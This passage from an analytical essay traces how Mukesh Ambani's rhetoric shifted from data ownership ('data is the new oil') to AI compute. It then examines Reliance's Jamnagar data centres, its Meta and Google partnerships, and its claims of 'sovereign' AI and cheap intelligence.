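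The same submission made a large exception for anonymised data, meaning records without names or other identifying details, which Jio wanted companies to be free to share and process without asking anyone. TRAI noted the objection that researchers had identified people in such records. The exception is also hard to reconcile with Ambani's later promise, in which he said that a company should share the gains if it used someone's data "in any way". Jio also told TRAI that telecom customers already had "relevant and sufficient control" over their data, which suggests that it saw the problem mainly in other companies.

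The privacy policies of Jio's services give customers some say over their data, but do not make them its owners or pay them for its use. Reliance Industries' *Privacy Policy*, which covers one of the Jio apps, says that the company does not sell personal information but may pass it to partners and advertisers. JioThings' *Privacy Policy* promises to request fresh consent when a customer asks to share information with an outside app. It also lets the company's partners use personal information to provide their services.

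Ambani said that the sharing had to be transparent. Customers may be receiving their share as cheap mobile data and free apps, as Jio could argue, but they can't tell from their phone bills how much of the low price, if any, is payment for their data.

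## How did the argument about data become an argument about AI?

In his speeches between August 2024 and June 2026, Ambani talked less about the data that Indians produce and more about the computing power that AI needs, which India is short of. He still warned against depending on other countries and promised very low prices. But in these speeches he no longer argued that Indians should own their data and share in the profits from it.

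### The slogan disappears

Judging by the published texts, Ambani made his case for AI without calling data the new oil. The phrase does not appear in Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2024* (2024), the full record of that year's shareholder meeting. The transcript mentions oil only as a business, and when Ambani mentioned data, he usually meant either the mobile data that Jio sells or the files that AI would process for its customers.

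In August 2025 he had a new metaphor. He told shareholders that AI could be called "the new Kamdhenu", after the cow in Hindu myth that grants wishes, according to Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025), which printed most of the speech and belongs to Reliance. (In one well-known legend a king tries to seize the cow from the sage who keeps her, so even this metaphor comes with a dispute over ownership.)

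The slogan is also missing from the published excerpts of his speech at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. He still listed "data generation", along with demography and democracy, among the strengths that no other country could match, according to Business Today's *Jio will reduce the cost of AI* (2026). In 2017 he had argued that India was rich in data because of its population, but in this speech he listed data as one strength among several.

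At the shareholder meeting of 19 June 2026, Ambani left most of the detail about AI to his son Akash, who runs Jio. Neither used the slogan when they spoke about Jio and AI, according to Reliance Industries' *49thAGM Transcript* (2026).

### Computing power takes the place of oil

At the summit, Ambani said that the biggest constraint in AI was the scarcity and high cost of "compute", rather than talent or imagination. Compute is the computing power that AI runs on, which requires specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Companies need it both to train a model and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer people's questions.

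Compute resembles oil much more closely than data does. Two companies can hold copies of the same records, but they can't both use the same chip at full capacity at once. Compute is also expensive, and India buys the most advanced chips abroad, as it does most of its crude. In 2021 Ambani had said that oil made only a few countries rich. At the summit he warned of a future in which compute was concentrated and "barriers of capital and geography" kept AI in the rich countries of the Global North. This is close to his earlier description of oil, though he did not make the comparison himself.

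Ambani also changed his argument about imports. In 2017 he boasted that India did not need to import the new oil, but in 2026 he warned that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence". The warning is the better argument because India does buy AI from other countries.

"Cannot afford" could mean that foreign AI costs too much or that depending on it is too dangerous. At the summit Ambani seems to have meant mainly the cost, since he immediately promised lower prices. By June he was talking about security, telling shareholders that India had learned from wars and broken supply chains to become self-reliant in critical resources and technologies, and that energy and AI self-sufficiency "must become our national missions". A cheap American model would solve the problem of cost, but if India fears being cut off, it needs AI that it can keep running without American help.

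Energy, once Ambani's metaphor for data, also became part of Reliance's AI plans. The company plans to generate solar electricity in Kutch, Gujarat, to power its AI data centres, and Ambani spoke at the summit of up to 10 gigawatts of surplus green power. In August 2025 he had said that Reliance was laying the foundation for India to free itself from energy imports by 2047.

### Can AI become as cheap as mobile data?

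Ambani promised at the summit to cut the cost of intelligence "as dramatically as we did the cost of data". Here "data" means gigabytes, but the "data generation" he praised in the same speech must mean information. He was still using the word in both senses ten years after he first compared data to oil.

The plan for cheap AI is much like the plan for cheap mobile data. In 2024 Mukesh Ambani argued that AI should work on any device, so the models and users' files should be kept in the cloud, on Jio's computers rather than on the phone. He called this "Connected Intelligence". A cheap phone can't run a powerful model, but it can send a question over the network and show the answer. In 2026 Akash Ambani proposed the same idea for ₹999 phones, with some of the computing done at the edge of the network, close to the user. This suits Jio because people need a connection to reach the AI. He also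 expected AI to increase network traffic, and bundles that include AI to raise Jio's revenue per user.

An extra gigabyte costs Jio almost nothing to carry, but every answer from an AI model takes chip time and electricity, so a free AI offer gets more expensive as people use it more. Reliance controlled most of what it needed to cut the price of mobile data, but in AI it depends on the price of other companies' chips and, for some services, their models. Cheap solar power would reduce only the electricity costs.

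The promise is also harder to check than the one Ambani made in 2016, when he named a price of ₹50 a gigabyte. In 2024 he aimed for the lowest inference cost in the world, and in 2026 Akash Ambani said that AI would become "dramatically more affordable" by the end of the decade. Neither man gave a starting price or a target price.

### From owning data to storing it in India

In 2018 Ambani said that a company making money from a person's data should share the gains. In his AI speeches he replaced this with a promise about where data would be kept, which does not determine who may profit from it. In August 2024 he said that Jio's AI models and services would be "hosted within India's borders" and comply with Indian privacy rules. At the summit he called for "data residency", meaning that data stays in a particular country, as one of AI's core guarantees.

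Jio meanwhile asked customers for more of their data. In 2024 Ambani offered them up to 100 gigabytes of free cloud storage for photos, videos and documents, and said that with data stored in the cloud, AI could deliver "personalised services". This is an odd sequel to his comparison with a bank locker, because the personalised services would work only if Jio's AI had access to what customers stored.

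In June 2026, Jio presented products that go further. A customer will be able to say "Hey Jio" during a phone call to bring in an AI agent, which can tell up to ten speakers apart, transcribe what they say and send everyone a summary. Jio carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day. TeleFrame, a product for the home, has agents that are supposed to know a family's routines and "the room around you".

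The company promised that these agents would act only with the customer's permission. If Jio keeps this promise, it protects customers and gives them some control over their data, but not ownership or a share of the proceeds. It is less clear how permission works on a phone call, which involves at least two people. An earlier version that Jio demonstrated in 2024 announced to everyone on the line that it was recording. In 2026 the presenter said the agent would join "only with your consent" but did not explain how the other people on the call would give theirs.

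Ambani still connected data with wealth in June 2026, when he told shareholders that Reliance's retail business had a "wealth of data" about Indian consumers that helped it offer better products. In 2018 he had said such wealth belonged to the consumers.

### The plan and the money

In August 2025, Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence, an AI subsidiary that would build data centres, manage partnerships with foreign companies, develop AI services for Indians and recruit researchers. He called it Jio Intelligence at the summit, but by June it was Reliance Intelligence again. Reliance Industries owns all of it, so people who bought shares in Jio Platforms did not get a direct stake in it.

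The main site is Jamnagar, in Gujarat, where Reliance also has its oil refinery. Ambani first told shareholders about plans for gigawatt-scale data centres there in August 2024. A year later he said work had begun, and in February 2026 he said more than 120 megawatts would come online in the second half of the year. Akash Ambani repeated in June that the first 120 megawatts would be ready by the end of 2026. Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) also carried his statement. In early December the deadline was less than a month away, and even if Reliance meets it, the company will have about an eighth of one gigawatt.

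Akash Ambani also said that Reliance was bringing a first batch of Nvidia's GB300 chips into use. He said the batch matched more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for inference, and that the full 120 megawatts could support the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s. The actual number of chips is probably much smaller, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s.

The services are further behind. They include an assistant for the public and tools for shopkeepers, patients, students and farmers, and Reliance Intelligence is designing them for 22 Indian languages. Mukesh Ambani described the shopkeepers' tool, AI Vyapar, in 2024, and in 2026 Akash Ambani was still describing what it would do. Akash said that Jio was building its AI in Indian languages from the start rather than translating from English. If that works, it could matter more to a Marathi-speaking farmer than who owns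 the chips.

At the summit Ambani pledged that Jio and Reliance would invest ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $110 billion) over seven years. That averages ₹1.43 lakh crore a year, almost the same as the ₹1.44 lakh crore that the whole Reliance group, including its refineries, shops and phone network, invested in the year to March 2026. So the group must either roughly double its investment or count toward the pledge much of what it would have spent anyway, for example on solar farms and Jio's network. Counting existing spending seems likelier, at least in the early years, since the plan includes both green power and computing inside the network. Ambani did not say how much would go on AI alone.

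Jio's share offering will not pay for much of this. Ambani had aimed to list the company in the first half of 2026, but it listed only in October, at a valuation of $137 billion, according to The National's *Reliance’s Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026). In June, Jio planned to use ₹27,500 crore of the proceeds to repay its telecom subsidiary's debts, according to The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026). If it kept to that figure, the repayment took about nine-tenths of the ₹30,213 crore it raised. The entire offering came to only about 3% of the seven-year pledge.

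### How sovereign is the "sovereign" AI?

Akash Ambani called the Jamnagar project "India's sovereign AI backbone". "Sovereign" can describe the chips, the models, the buildings or the data, and Reliance's claim is much stronger for some than for others.

The claim of Indian control is strongest for the data centres themselves. Reliance is building them in India, plans to power them from its own solar farms and will run them itself. Indian courts have jurisdiction over them, and no foreign company can cut off their electricity.

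Ambani said that India could not afford to rent intelligence, but one of the largest projects at Jamnagar is for Meta. In June 2026 the two companies announced a 168-megawatt data centre, which Reliance will build within two years and then operate, leasing capacity to Meta. It will have 40% more capacity than the first phase of the "sovereign" backbone. According to the joint statement in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), it will serve "Meta's global infrastructure" and support Meta's core business as well as its AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* that big technology companies are looking for cheaper power and land.

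This is reasonable as business, since India gets investment and Reliance gets a large tenant. But a data centre in Gujarat that works for Meta does not give India any control over AI, and Meta's systems do not become sovereign Indian AI just because they run there. The profits from what Meta does there go to Meta's shareholders.

The chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Once they are installed, Reliance can decide what to run on them, which matters a lot in an emergency. But it can't make more, and it will have to replace them as they age. The American government can restrict exports of advanced chips, as it has done to China. So the supply that Ambani calls the biggest constraint on AI is also the part of the system India controls least.

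Companies have more control over some AI models than others. Gemini belongs to Google, which can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Meta releases its Llama models for others to download and run on their own machines. Reliance and Meta have formed a joint venture to adapt Llama for Indian companies, with hosting in India and the freedom to move a model elsewhere. A company with its own copy can keep using it even if Meta stops developing Llama, but it would still need Meta or somebody else to produce a better model. Reliance also uses foreign AI in its own products. Its streaming service, JioHotstar, introduced a search feature powered by OpenAI's ChatGPT in the year to March 2026.

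Users' data is the hardest part to judge. Reliance promises to host its own services in India. But Jio also gives hundreds of millions of customers free access to Google AI Pro, a paid version of Google's Gemini service. Akash Ambani mentioned the offer to shareholders without saying how long it would stay free, where Google would store customers' questions or what it could do with them. The offer resembles Jio's free launch in 2016, except that this time much of the knowledge about users may go to Google. By Mukesh Ambani's 2018 argument, Indians should at least be told what Google gains from the offer.

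Google and Meta own parts of Jio Platforms, so they also stand to gain from what Jio earns by selling AI to its customers. But their stakes do not give them a share of Reliance Intelligence.

### Reliance's case for partners

Reliance is open about its dependence on foreign technology. "No company, however large, can build the future alone," Akash Ambani told shareholders, and he proposed combining the best foreign technology with Indian infrastructure, knowledge and rules. His father said at the summit that AI works through sharing rather than hoarding. This position is reasonable, because if Reliance refused to use foreign chips and models until Indian ones were as good, its customers might wait many years for worse and more expensive AI.

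Reliance got rich in oil by importing crude and selling refined products. It now proposes to import chips and models and sell AI services. The old line that intelligent data is the new petrol would suit this plan better than anything Ambani said about India's abundance of data.

Ambani gave a further reason at the summit, saying that competition in AI had shifted from who had the best model to who could get AI into wide use fastest. If he is right, Reliance is well placed, since Jio has more than 524 million customers. But his claim weakens his own warning about renting intelligence. If good models are easy to come by, India can rent them from whichever company charges least, with little danger. If the best model still matters a great deal, Reliance is renting the most important part from Google.

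His best reply would be that renting is safe for a company that can change suppliers. Reliance can do this with oil. Its refineries processed 60 grades of crude in the year to March 2024, 13 of them for the first time, so no single producer could dictate terms to it. It could probably replace Gemini with another model too, at some cost. But Akash Ambani named only one supplier for the advanced chips at Jamnagar.
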